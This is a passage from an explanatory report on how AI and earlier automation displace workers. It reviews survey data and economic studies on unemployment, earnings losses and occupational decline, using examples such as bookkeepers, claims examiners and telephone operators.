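The conversion requires strong assumptions, such as that AI time rises in proportion to exposure and that employment responds equally to AI time in every occupation. Meng and Chen also made some choices after seeing the results. One version of the Budget Lab comparison seemed to rule out full conversion, but that result disappeared when they ran many more simulations.

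### What a survey of occupations misses

A monthly survey counts the people who are unemployed that month, while lost jobs accumulate over years. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of lost jobs put someone into unemployment, and that 45 percent of the unemployed leave unemployment each month. Suppose employers cut 1,000 jobs a month in one occupation. That adds 250 people a month to the unemployed, and the increase levels off at about 560, when as many of them leave each month as arrive. After 20 months employers have cut 20,000 jobs, but the increase in unemployment equals less than 3 percent of that total.

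Each month 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment, but only 24 percent find a job. The others stop looking, perhaps to retire, study or care for someone, and are no longer counted as unemployed. The unemployment rate also does not reflect moves into worse jobs, since people who take them count as employed.

People who never got a first job are even harder to find in the survey, which assigns the unemployed to an occupation by their last job. Anthropic points out that many new entrants have no previous job and so drop out of any comparison by exposure. Job titles also hide changes in the work. An adjuster who used to write reports and now corrects a model's drafts has the same title, even if the new work needs less skill and the next person to do it will earn less.

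Some errors exaggerate displacement instead. If workers laid off from exposed occupations take jobs in less exposed ones, employment falls in the first group and rises in the second, so the difference between the groups overstates the number of jobs lost.

### Why losses may appear before new jobs

Employment statistics may also record job losses before they record the jobs that replace them. Esposito and Zhang argue that an established firm can use a cheaper method as soon as it works, because it already has a product and customers. A new business has to develop a product, find buyers and grow before it hires. Its founder may work alone for years without appearing in payroll figures.

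They look for this pattern in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million US jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of nearly a million. By 1998, firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42 percent of payroll jobs. These totals are weak evidence about the effects of technology, however, because a firm in its first year has no jobs to lose and new firms add jobs in most periods.

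The comparison between industries is more relevant. Esposito and Zhang measured each industry's exposure to automation patents and tracked firms founded before 1977 separately from newer ones. By 1982, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with job losses at the older firms equal to about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment, and with almost no gain at the newer ones. By 1998, the loss had grown to 9 percent and the gain at newer firms had reached 6 percent. Only the early loss is statistically clear. The later gain could be due to chance, so the evidence that new jobs eventually replaced many of the lost ones is weak.

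In their model, the loss of paid hours depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI became 50 percent more efficient overnight, paid hours would fall by 4.6 percent at once and take about three years to recover. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, hours would fall by only about 0.2 percent and recover after roughly seven years.

Data from US workplaces up to early 2026 show no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models, either in jobs at new workplaces or in job losses at existing ones. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their slow scenario predicts this result, but that it would also appear if AI had no effect on payrolls. They find more change in business start-ups, citing studies in which the number of new businesses formed rose by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI could help most.

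Any new jobs may go to people other than those who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson note that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became computer programmers. A claims clerk laid off in one city gains little when a start-up in another hires two engineers, even if the total number of jobs nationwide stays the same.

### Small, or early

Those who think displacement is small cite the evidence above about unemployment and experienced workers, and they doubt companies that blame AI for layoffs. SIEPR notes that some of these firms appear to be cutting staff they over-hired during the pandemic, or freeing up cash to invest in AI. Computers were also slow to change the economy: firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the productivity gains did not appear until the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised and retrained their staff.

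Those who think it is early reply that the data come from a period of light use. The share of euro area workers using AI on the job rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail, and a null result from 2024 is weak evidence about the effects of a technology that is improving and spreading this fast. Brookings considers the research inconclusive and thinks it premature to claim that AI has already harmed particular groups, though the same caution should apply to claims that it has not.

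The two sides can agree about 2026 and still expect very different things by 2030. Tawil traces the wider dispute to disagreement over how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs the economy will create in response. People who expect gradual change over decades cite AI's unreliable output and the slowness of organisations to adapt. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, think that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and that new jobs will not fully replace them.

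For established workers, the speed of job losses may matter as much as the final number of jobs. If employment of the roughly 1.5 million US bookkeeping clerks fell to 0.77 of its present level, as in the case of weak demand above, about 345,000 jobs would disappear. About 144,000 clerks leave the occupation each year, so over ten years employers could make the cut without dismissals by leaving one vacancy in four unfilled. If the same cut happened in a single year, they would have to dismiss about 200,000 clerks even if they hired nobody.

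## What workers lose when they lose a job

If employers dismissed 200,000 bookkeeping clerks in a year, most would probably find work again, but many would earn less for a long time. That is the usual pattern after job loss from any cause, including factory closures, mergers and recessions. It has to serve as the baseline for automation too, because there is hardly any data yet on what happens to people displaced by AI.

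### The January 2026 survey

Every second January, the US government adds questions about job loss to its monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask whether anyone aged 20 or over lost or left a job in the previous three calendar years, and why. The definition of a displaced worker given earlier comes from this survey and excludes people whose seasonal job ended or whose own business failed.

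The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 7.4 million people were displaced from 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey. Its headline figures cover only the 3.3 million who had been with their employer for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of these long-tenured workers had a job, 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent were neither working nor looking for work. Employers had abolished the positions of 44.4 percent of them, compared with 37.5 percent in *Worker Displacement* (2024). Most jobs lost to office software would count as abolished positions, but so would many jobs lost to mergers and budget cuts.

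| Occupation of lost job | Long-tenured workers displaced, 2023–25 | Working, January 2026 | Unemployed | Not in the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, professional and related | 1,545,000 | 65.3% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Sales and office | 528,000 | 69.2% | 21.3% | 9.5% |
| Sales only | 211,000 | 77.3% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| Office and administrative support only | 316,000 | 63.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% |
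| All occupations | 3,324,000 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |

Of the six office occupations described earlier, secretaries, bookkeepers and customer service representatives belong to the office and administrative support group, while claims adjusters, human resources specialists and paralegals belong to the management and professional group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found little difference between the broad groups in the share of displaced workers who were working again.

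Former office support workers were the most likely to be unemployed, at 29.5 percent. Two years earlier the figure was 17.0 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job* (2024). The share with jobs fell less sharply, from 68.4 to 63.9 percent, because most of the rise in unemployment came from a fall in the share who had stopped looking for work. The sample is also small, with perhaps 100 to 150 respondents representing 316,000 people.

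Many workers who lose a job earn less in their next one. About 1.6 million long-tenured workers had lost a full-time job as an employee and held another one by January 2026. Among those who reported their old pay, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. More than a quarter earned at least 20 percent less.

The 49 percent figure leaves out everyone without a full-time job, so the share of all displaced workers who had matched their old pay was much lower. If the people who did not report their old pay resembled those who did, about 780,000 of the 3.3 million, or fewer than one in four, had a new full-time job that paid at least as much as their old one. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some people lost part-time jobs and others now earn well from their own businesses.

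The survey is a limited guide to automation. It relies on people's memories of up to three years earlier, and it groups people who lost a job in January 2023 with people who had only a month to find a new one. The focus on long tenure leaves out most young workers. Of the 593,000 displaced people aged 20 to 24, only 54,000 had held the job for three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no figures by education, so graduates cannot be compared with others. Interviewers do not ask about automation, so a bookkeeper whose employer bought new software and one whose employer hired an outside firm could both truthfully answer that the employer had abolished their position.

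### Comparing displaced workers with those who stayed

The survey also does not measure what people would have earned if they had kept their jobs. Suppose a bookkeeper loses a $50,000 job and five years later earns $51,000 elsewhere. By the survey's measure, the bookkeeper has recovered. But if similar bookkeepers who kept their jobs now earn $58,000, losing the job costs the bookkeeper $7,000 a year.

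Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, measured this gap with what economists now call an event study. They used Pennsylvania's unemployment insurance records, which gave each worker's quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 and the size of each employer. Their sample had 9,568 people who left an employer between 1980 and 1986, and 14,028 who stayed. All had worked for their employer since at least 1974, and most of the leavers were in their thirties or forties.

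The equation is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is what worker i earned in quarter t. The worker effect αᵢ captures everything permanent about the worker that affects pay, such as ability or schooling. The time effect γₜ is the change in everyone's pay in that quarter. Studies with annual data use year effects instead. The term βxᵢₜ adjusts for age and sex, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained.

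The variable Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if worker i left the employer k quarters before t, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k are quarters before the worker left. Each δₖ is therefore the average gap between what displaced workers earned k quarters after the job ended and what they would have been expected to earn then. In the bookkeeping example, α is $50,000, γ is $8,000 and δ is −$7,000, which add up to the $51,000 the displaced bookkeeper earns.

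The workers who stayed are the comparison group. Their Ds are all zero, so their earnings help show how pay changes with the economy and with age when people keep their jobs. Without them, a recession that lowered everyone's pay would look like an effect of displacement. Employers may also lay off people who were already paid less, and the worker effects address this by comparing each person's later earnings with their own past earnings.

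But a worker effect cannot correct for a recent decline in someone's performance. Jacobson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who left firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 percent. An employer cutting that many people is less likely to be choosing them for poor work. Six years after leaving, these workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, or 25 percent of their previous earnings. The gap had barely narrowed since the third year. People who left healthier firms, many of whom had probably quit, recovered within three to five years.

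Workers at the shrinking firms also began earning less than expected about three years before they lost their jobs. The gap reached about $1,000 in their last quarter, partly because of temporary layoffs. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that using only the final year's pay as the baseline would have made the estimated loss nearly 50 percent smaller. Surveys that record only the pay on the lost job have the same weakness.

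Losses differed widely between industries. Five years after losing their jobs, workers displaced from primary metals were losing $11,200 a year, while those from finance and services were losing $2,530, or about a tenth of the median displaced worker's previous pay. The finance and services figure may be closer to what office workers lost, although those industries also employ many people outside offices.

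The estimated loss depends on the comparison group. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who kept their jobs throughout the period, which is more security than most workers have. When they instead compared displaced workers only with those who stayed at the same shrinking firms, the estimated loss fell by about 20 percent, because the workers who stayed had lost some pay too. A study of automation would have the same problem. If software held down the pay of every claims clerk, comparing dismissed clerks with those who stayed would leave out the loss they shared.

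### How recessions change the loss

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, applied the method to Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Their main sample was men aged 50 or under who had worked for the same employer for at least three years and lost their jobs when that employer cut at least 30 percent of its staff. They estimated a separate equation for each year of displacement, which let them compare workers displaced in strong economic years with those displaced in weak ones.

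Men displaced in recessions lost 39 percent of their previous earnings in the first year, compared with 25 percent for those displaced in expansions. Ten to twenty years later, losses were still 15 to 20 percent for the recession group and about 10 percent for the expansion group.

To add up losses over 20 years, Davis and von Wachter discounted later ones by 5 percent a year, since money received later is worth less today:

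present value = L₁ + L₂/1.05 + L₃/1.05² + … + L₂₀/1.05¹⁹

where Lₛ is the loss in year s. They estimated L directly for the first ten years and assumed that it then shrank at a constant rate, because many workers' records stopped too early to show the rest.

The hypothetical analyst described earlier lost $43,000 in the first year and $14,000 in each later year. The sum over 20 years is about $212,000, or 2.9 years of the old $72,000 salary. The men in the study lost an average of 1.4 years' pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were displaced, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8 percent, so the analyst's assumed loss is typical of a very bad labour market.

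The loss doubles between those two levels of unemployment, but it differs less between official recessions, when it is 2.5 years' pay, and expansions, when it is 1.6. Many workers lose their jobs after a recession has officially ended, while unemployment is still high. Unemployment explains only about a quarter of the variation in losses from one year of displacement to another.

When unemployment was below 5 percent, as it was in late 2026, the average loss was about one year's pay. A displaced office worker might still lose more, because banks and insurers can be cutting staff while the national rate is low.

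Davis and von Wachter followed the method of von Wachter, Song and Manchester, who had tested whether the choice of comparison group inflated the estimated losses. Adding people who had quit or left in smaller layoffs to that group lowered the estimates by about a quarter. The three concluded that the larger estimates are closer to the truth, partly because they got similar results by comparing everyone at firms that had mass layoffs with everyone at firms that did not. That comparison does not depend on which workers an employer chose to dismiss.

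### Where the loss comes from

Time without work accounts for much of the first year's loss but little of the later loss. Most displaced workers return to work, and the median worker's loss is about as large as the average, so a few people who never work again cannot explain the later loss. Simple models of job search also imply that time out of work is a minor part of the total. In those models, people who find a new job soon earn what they did before, and the lifetime loss is about a tenth of the one Davis and von Wachter measured. Even a model in which people start again in low-paid jobs and work their way up produces less than a quarter of the measured loss.

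The rest of the loss is mainly lower pay in the new job, and economists disagree about why it is lower. Imagine an analyst who would earn $30 an hour at an average employer. She earns $36 because her firm pays everyone $3 more than average and her unusually good fit for the job adds another $3. If she moves to an average-paying firm where she fits just as well, she earns $33 because she loses the employer's premium. She also earns $33 if she moves to another firm that pays the same premium but where she is an ordinary fit, because she loses the extra pay that came from her good match with the old job. Economists can estimate an employer's premium by tracking how people's pay changes when they change employers.

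*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) found that in Washington State, only 17 percent of displaced workers' earnings losses came from losing an employer premium, the extra pay some employers give to comparable workers. Seventy percent of displaced workers moved to employers that paid the same premium or a higher one, yet their hourly wages still fell substantially and recovered slowly. The loss of a good match between worker and employer explained more than half of the fall in wages.

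In Germany, by contrast, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* that displaced workers' wages stayed low mainly because they moved to lower-paying firms. These moves also explained why losses nearly doubled in downturns, while changes in the kind of worker who lost a job explained little of the increase. Losses were larger for people who spent longer out of work.

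Both results may be right for their own labour markets. Many German employers follow wage agreements that cover a whole industry, so whether a new employer is part of one may matter more there. The cause of the loss affects what would help a dismissed claims examiner. If she lost her employer's pay premium, she could recover most of it by joining another high-paying insurer, although that would be difficult if all the insurers were cutting staff at once. If she lost a good match, she could join an equally generous insurer and still earn less until she found a job that suited her as well as the old one.

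The effect of lost skills is harder to separate from these causes. In Pennsylvania, workers who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less than expected, while those who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 percent less. The first group's skills may have been less useful in their new jobs, or manufacturing may just have paid better. But even workers who found a job in the same narrowly defined industry lost about a fifth of their earnings, so much of the loss was tied to the particular employer.

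If displaced workers earned less mainly because their knowledge of one firm's systems was no longer useful, their earnings should catch up as they learned the new firm's systems. Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced workers' earnings did not grow faster after the job loss than they would have grown without it, which is weak evidence against this explanation. The losses could still come from skills that have lost their value at every firm, which is the greater danger when a whole occupation shrinks.

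Under the bargaining formula given earlier, a worker who is replacement-level to the employer loses little beyond the months spent looking for a new job. Most people in these studies had been with one employer for years, and some had probably become well matched to their jobs. Their losses may therefore be larger than those of a graduate two years into a first office job, although Davis and von Wachter report that workers with less than three years in a job also see noticeable declines in earnings.

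### Insecurity and health

Workers who lose one long-held job are more likely to lose the next. Their employment and earnings remain less stable for up to ten years, and many change industry or occupation several times. Those who quickly find a steady job in their old industry earn significantly more than the rest.

Some also lose their health. Among the Pennsylvania men who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s, death rates rose by up to 100 percent in the first years after the layoff and were still higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted for the rest of their lives, the men would die 1 to 1.5 years sooner. Davis and von Wachter describe this as a very bad case, since the recession was unusually deep in Pennsylvania. But researchers have also found higher death rates after job loss in Sweden and Norway, where health insurance does not depend on having a job.

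Unemployment benefits replace little of the lost pay. Even Germany's long-lasting benefits replaced only a modest share, because most of the loss comes after people are back at work and no longer qualify.

### Graduates and older workers

None of these American studies directly shows what graduates lose. The Pennsylvania records listed each worker's year of birth, sex and tenure, but not schooling. Davis and von Wachter also divide their results by age, sex and tenure, not by schooling. Occupation is the closest substitute, but it is imperfect because so many graduates are underemployed.

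Professional workers used to have a good chance of finding the same kind of work again. In February 1998, during a technology boom, they were the most likely of all displaced workers with new jobs to be back in their old occupation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced professional workers most likely to return to same occupation* (1999). In January 2026, 20.4 percent of long-tenured workers displaced from professional jobs were unemployed, up from 9.4 percent two years earlier, which the Bureau treats as a statistically significant increase. Among those displaced from management, business and financial jobs, a group that includes claims adjusters and human resources specialists, the share with jobs rose from 55.9 to 65.4 percent over the same two years. These changes roughly offset each other, so the figures for the two groups combined hardly changed.

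*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the published version of the Pennsylvania study, reports that losses depended only slightly on age and sex, but almost everyone in the study was under 50. Davis and von Wachter covered a wider range of ages.

| Men's age when displaced | Loss in years of previous pay | Loss as a share of expected earnings | Same share, if displaced in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
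| 21–30 | 2.1 | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| 31–40 | 1.2 | 7.7% | 16.0% |
| 41–50 | 1.8 | 15.9% | 21.9% |
| 51–60 | 1.8 | 24.0% | 31.1% |

The youngest men had the largest losses in years of previous pay, because their pay had been low and would normally have risen quickly. But they lost a much smaller share of their expected earnings than men in their fifties did. The calculation covers 20 years for men displaced before 41, 15 years for those in their forties and 10 for the oldest group, who were closer to retirement. Women aged 21 to 50 lost an average of 1.5 years' pay, compared with 1.7 years for men of the same ages.

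Older workers are also more likely to stop working altogether. In January 2026, 57.3 percent of long-tenured displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had found another job, compared with 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54. About one in five of the older group had left the labour force, compared with one in eleven of the younger group.

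## What happens when the whole occupation shrinks

A bookkeeper whose employer closes can usually take most of her skills to another firm, but if software has made those skills less valuable everywhere, other firms will pay less for them too. Studies of mass layoffs probably mix the two situations, since some of the factory workers they follow were in trades declining nationwide and others were not. Later studies separate the two situations by looking at which occupation people moved to, or whether technology was changing the one they left.

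### Skills that lose value at every employer

Consider a claims examiner who earns $78,000, about the median for claims work. Suppose she could earn $50,000 in any ordinary office job, her knowledge of claims adds $20,000, and her fit with her current insurer, including knowing its systems and people, adds $8,000.

If her insurer closes its claims office, she can join another insurer for $70,000, a loss of 10 percent. If every insurer has automated claims examination, she earns $50,000, a loss of 36 percent. If insurers still hire examiners but pay half as much extra for knowledge of claims, she earns $60,000.

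The $50,000 may also fall if many other examiners apply for the same office jobs. Under the bargaining formula given earlier, examiners who keep their jobs could then earn less too.

### Staying in the occupation or moving down

The examiner's loss therefore depends heavily on whether she can remain in claims work. Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, measured how much this matters for displaced workers in general. The sample, drawn from the government's displaced worker surveys from 1984 to 2018, includes 24,920 people who had lost a full-time job in the previous three years and had found another. Between 45 and 67 percent had changed occupation, depending on how finely occupations are divided.

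Huckfeldt ranked occupations by average wage and compared each person's new weekly pay with the old. The table converts the estimates to percentages.

| Occupation of the new job | Fall in pay, job lost in an expansion | Fall in pay, job lost in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Better paid | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Lower paid | 17.2% | 21.7% |

These figures are for white male college graduates, the reference group in Huckfeldt's equation. The equation allows the average loss to differ by education but uses the same percentage loss from moving down for everyone, so the figures are not a separate measurement for graduates.

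In an expansion, about 27 percent of the reference group moved to a lower-paid occupation and 25 percent to a higher-paid one. Recessions raised the share moving down by about 3 percentage points and barely changed the share moving up.

The surveys suggest that a move to a lower-paid occupation often lasts. People who had lost their jobs more than two years earlier were as likely to be in a lower-paid occupation as those who had lost them more recently. In the earlier group, those who had moved down were still earning about 14 percent less than before if they had lost the job in an expansion, and about 24 percent less if they had lost it in a recession. Those who had lost a job in an expansion but had not moved down were back to roughly their old pay.

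To follow workers for longer, Huckfeldt used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviewed the same American families repeatedly, and compared displaced workers with people who had not lost a job in the past ten years. In the year of the job loss, earnings fell by 42 percent for those who changed occupation and 21 percent for those who did not. Those who stayed in their occupation recovered within a few years, but those who changed were still about 10 percent behind after ten years, mostly because of lower hourly wages.

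Changing occupation may not have caused all of this gap. Employers may have turned down the weaker workers in an occupation, who would have earned less in later years anyway. Huckfeldt's own explanation is that employers become choosier in recessions, so some skilled workers give up on skilled jobs and look for work that does not use their skills.

When an occupation shrinks, the average loss could rise just because more people have to move to lower-paid occupations. With the shares and losses above, 48 percent stay, 25 percent move up and 27 percent move down, and pay falls by about 8 percent on average. If half of those who would have stayed had to move down instead, the average fall would be about 11 percent, assuming the lower-paid occupations could absorb them without wages there falling.

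### When employers ask for new skills

An occupation can also become harder to re-enter even if it doesn't shrink. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, argue that new technology changes what employers require for newly created jobs, so people who lose their jobs and lack the new skills move to lower-paying occupations where their existing skills are still useful.

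Their simplest model has a skilled occupation and a fallback. When new technology arrives, new jobs in the skilled occupation pay more but require more skill. People already employed there can keep using the old tools at the old wage, so the change costs them nothing until they lose the job. Let γ (gamma) be the proportion by which the new jobs pay more than the old ones, η (eta) the proportion by which the fallback pays less, and π (pi) the share of displaced workers who lack the new skills. Displaced workers lose on average if

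π > γ / (η + γ)

Suppose the old job paid $60,000, the new version pays $66,000 and the fallback pays $42,000. Then γ is 0.1, η is 0.3 and the threshold is 25 percent. If 40 percent of displaced workers lack the new skills, average pay after job loss is $56,400, even though the other 60 percent gain $6,000 each.

To test this, Braxton and Taska used a database of nearly all online job advertisements to calculate how much the share asking for computer or software skills rose in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They then matched these figures to 6,742 people in the displaced worker surveys by the job each had lost. Where the increase was one standard deviation larger, displaced workers' earnings fell by a further 3.4 percent (Braxton and Taska, *Online Appendix*, 2022).

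The extra loss was about the same for people out of work for seven weeks or less as for those out for longer. Braxton and Taska infer that these workers had fallen behind while still employed, since seven weeks is too short to lose much skill.

Among workers who changed occupation, nearly 80 percent of the most exposed moved to one that had required fewer computer skills in 2007 than their old one, compared with 30 percent of the least exposed. Part of that difference may arise because the exposed occupations already required more computer skills than most, so more occupations ranked below them.

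Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, which alters the skills that jobs require. The figure is a share of lost earnings, not of layoffs. If displaced workers lost an average of $10,000 a year, technological change would account for $4,500 of that, whatever had caused the layoffs.

Business and finance occupations, which include claims adjusters and human resources specialists, had some of the largest increases in computer requirements. A separate study, *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022), examined advertisements for clerical jobs from 2007 and 2010 to 2016. When firms adopted new software for an office support job, they raised the skills they required of applicants. A secretary who had used the old software for years could keep the job and still not qualify for the same job elsewhere.

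On average, the occupations in Braxton and Taska's study did not shrink as their computer requirements rose, and their average pay grew faster than pay in other occupations. The results therefore mostly describe jobs that changed rather than disappeared. The economist Bana studied shrinking occupations by combining the same displaced worker surveys with estimates of each occupation's growth in each state. Among people who lost their jobs in the same state and year, those from shrinking occupations were out of work for longer and earned less once they found a job.

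### Occupations that technology has shrunk since 1980

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels estimated how much worse job loss is when technology is shrinking the occupation. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, they used long-running government surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. For each decade, they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most, and compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost other jobs and people who never lost one.

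People displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their real pay fell by over 3 percentage points more. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. By this estimate, if a $60,000 salary would have grown 30 percent to $78,000 without displacement, an ordinary displaced worker would reach about $75,000 and one from an occupation hit by technology about $72,000, roughly twice the shortfall.

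Mei and Rindels explain the larger losses mainly by occupational downgrading, as people moved into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less dealing with others. The gap was wider in recessions, when firms cut more of their routine jobs. People displaced between ages 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

The method sorts people by occupation, so it doesn't show why a particular person lost a job. A typist whose employer went bankrupt would count as displaced by technology if typing was in decline. This matters little for studying what happens next, since she faces the same shortage of typing jobs either way.

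### Telephone operators

The clearest historical case of automation removing an information-handling job is that of the telephone operator. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then installed mechanical switches that let customers dial calls themselves. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted to dial by 1940. When one of these cities converted, typically all at once, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

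Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace the existing operators across censuses ten years apart, since many of the women had married and changed their names. They compared each operator with similar working women from her neighbourhood, and compared cities that converted during the decade with cities that did not.

Operators in the converted cities were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, which removed roughly a third of the difference that would otherwise have remained between them and their neighbours. The effect was 12 to 14 points for women aged 26 and over, because more of them would otherwise have stayed in the job. Only about 1 in 100 of the affected women found a different job in the telephone industry as a result. Others, especially older women, stopped working, and those who still worked were more likely to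 be in lower-paid occupations.

A 1933 government report describes 78 operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 worked in other industries, including ten in shops, eight in clerical jobs and seven on private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of the 78 had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

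Young women who reached working age after the conversion fared better. Their employment rate did not fall, because jobs as secretaries, typists and restaurant staff grew enough to replace the missing operator jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. These other jobs made up for less of the loss in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of a large fall in local wages either, though the wage data are limited.

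When an earlier technology closed off switchboard work, office work was part of the fallback for the workers who came after the operators. That alternative may be less available now, because language models can do much of what secretaries and typists did. Switchboard work was also automated more abruptly than most work is likely to be today. The census did not record individual earnings for most of the period, so it cannot be used to measure the operators' losses in dollars.

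### Occupations that declined slowly

In Sweden, people in declining occupations lost much less on average. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) tracked Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013, grouping them by the occupation they held in 1985. They classed an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States had fallen by at least 25 percent since the mid-1980s. They confirmed that the same occupations had also done badly in Sweden, where employment in them fell by about 18 to 33 percent relative to other occupations.

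Workers in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less in total from 1986 to 2013 than people of similar age, education, income and location in other occupations. They earned about 2 percent less than people in similar occupations and industries. Edin and colleagues used administrative records on the whole population to check that the two groups also had similar scores on mental ability tests and similar parents. They regard 2 to 5 percent as an upper limit on the loss, because workers in the other occupations probably gained from new technology, which would widen the gap.

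Losing even a few percent of career earnings is substantial. Over 28 years, a 5 percent loss equals 1.4 years of average pay, and a 2 percent loss equals about seven months' pay. Workers both earned less while employed and spent more time out of work. Extra unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost employment, and some middle-aged workers retired slightly earlier.

Dutch evidence is similar. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues compared existing staff at private firms whose automation spending jumped between 2000 and 2016 with staff at similar firms that automated later. Workers at the automating firms were more likely to leave, and over five years they lost a total of about a tenth of one year's earnings. Most of the loss came from days without work, since their wage rates changed little. The firms shed workers much more gradually than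 firms with mass layoffs. Older workers bore a larger share of the loss.

Offshoring is a useful comparison for office workers because, like automation, it removes demand for a task without closing the employer. In *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, Liu and Trefler examined what happened to American white-collar workers between 1996 and 2007 as imports of services from China and India grew. Workers whose occupations faced more of these imports were more likely to move to lower-paid occupations or become unemployed, while those who stayed in the same occupation lost little. This matches Huckfeldt's finding that the largest losses are among workers who have to leave their occupation. But the imports were still small, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a sudden loss of demand.

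### Why the estimates range from small to severe

The Swedish loss of 2 to 5 percent is well below the 8 to 24 percent of expected earnings that American men lost after mass layoffs, depending on their age. One reason is that the Swedish study includes everyone in a declining occupation, and most of them were never dismissed. For example, if 200 people in an occupation of 1,000 lose their jobs and 15 percent of their later earnings, and the other 800 lose 1 percent because their pay grows more slowly, a study of the whole occupation would report an average loss of 3.8 percent, while a study of dismissed workers would report 15 percent.

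| Study | Includes people who kept their jobs | Evidence on graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Huckfeldt | No | Adjusts for education but assumes moving down costs everyone the same percentage |
| Braxton and Taska | No | Same effect for people with at least 14 years of schooling as for others |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Lichtenberg | No | Smaller losses for the college-educated |
| Feigenbaum and Gross | Yes | No separate estimate |
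| Edin and colleagues | Yes | Adjusts for education |

Workers' losses also depend on how quickly the occupation shrinks. Employers can manage a slow decline through retirements, and workers who see it coming can change jobs without becoming unemployed. The Swedish workers left declining occupations in large numbers, which probably also protected the wages of those who stayed. Telephone operators had far less time to adjust when their city converted all at once. Even in Sweden, losses were worse during the recession of the early 1990s.

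Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on finding work for the unemployed may also have helped. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in American data, with less precise estimates.

Losses also varied within occupations. Swedes who had been in the bottom third of their occupation's earnings in 1985 lost 8 to 11 percent. A simple model predicts the opposite. If anyone could change occupations easily, the best typists would lose most when demand for typing fell, because an excellent typist may be only an average cashier, while a poor typist earns little and can earn nearly as much as a cashier. Edin and colleagues can explain the pattern if changing occupations is hard, but easier for people who are good at the new job, perhaps because they find one sooner.

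Workers near the replacement level in their occupation are more likely to resemble the bottom third than the average, so the Swedish figure of 8 to 11 percent is the better guide for them. That figure applies to a slow decline. If an employer dismissed most of its claims staff in one year, their losses would be closer to those in the American studies of displaced workers.

### Pay cuts among white-collar job changers

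Recent American data on office workers look worse than the Swedish averages but are much harder to interpret. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found that 40 percent of white-collar workers who changed jobs at the end of 2025 took pay cuts of more than 10 percent. That was the highest share in at least a decade, according to Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026). Korn Ferry's *Switching Jobs for Less Pay?* dates the same figure to the second half of 2025.

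Revelio Labs' *Why switching jobs is no longer paying off* (2026) reports that the share of moves between employers that brought raises of at least 10 percent fell from about 54 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025. The share was about 48 percent in the mid-2010s, so the fall is partly a return to normal after an unusual hiring boom. Together, the shares with large raises and large cuts imply that only about a fifth of job changers had pay within 10 percent of what they earned before. That seems very low, so some of the large raises and cuts may be errors in the pay data.

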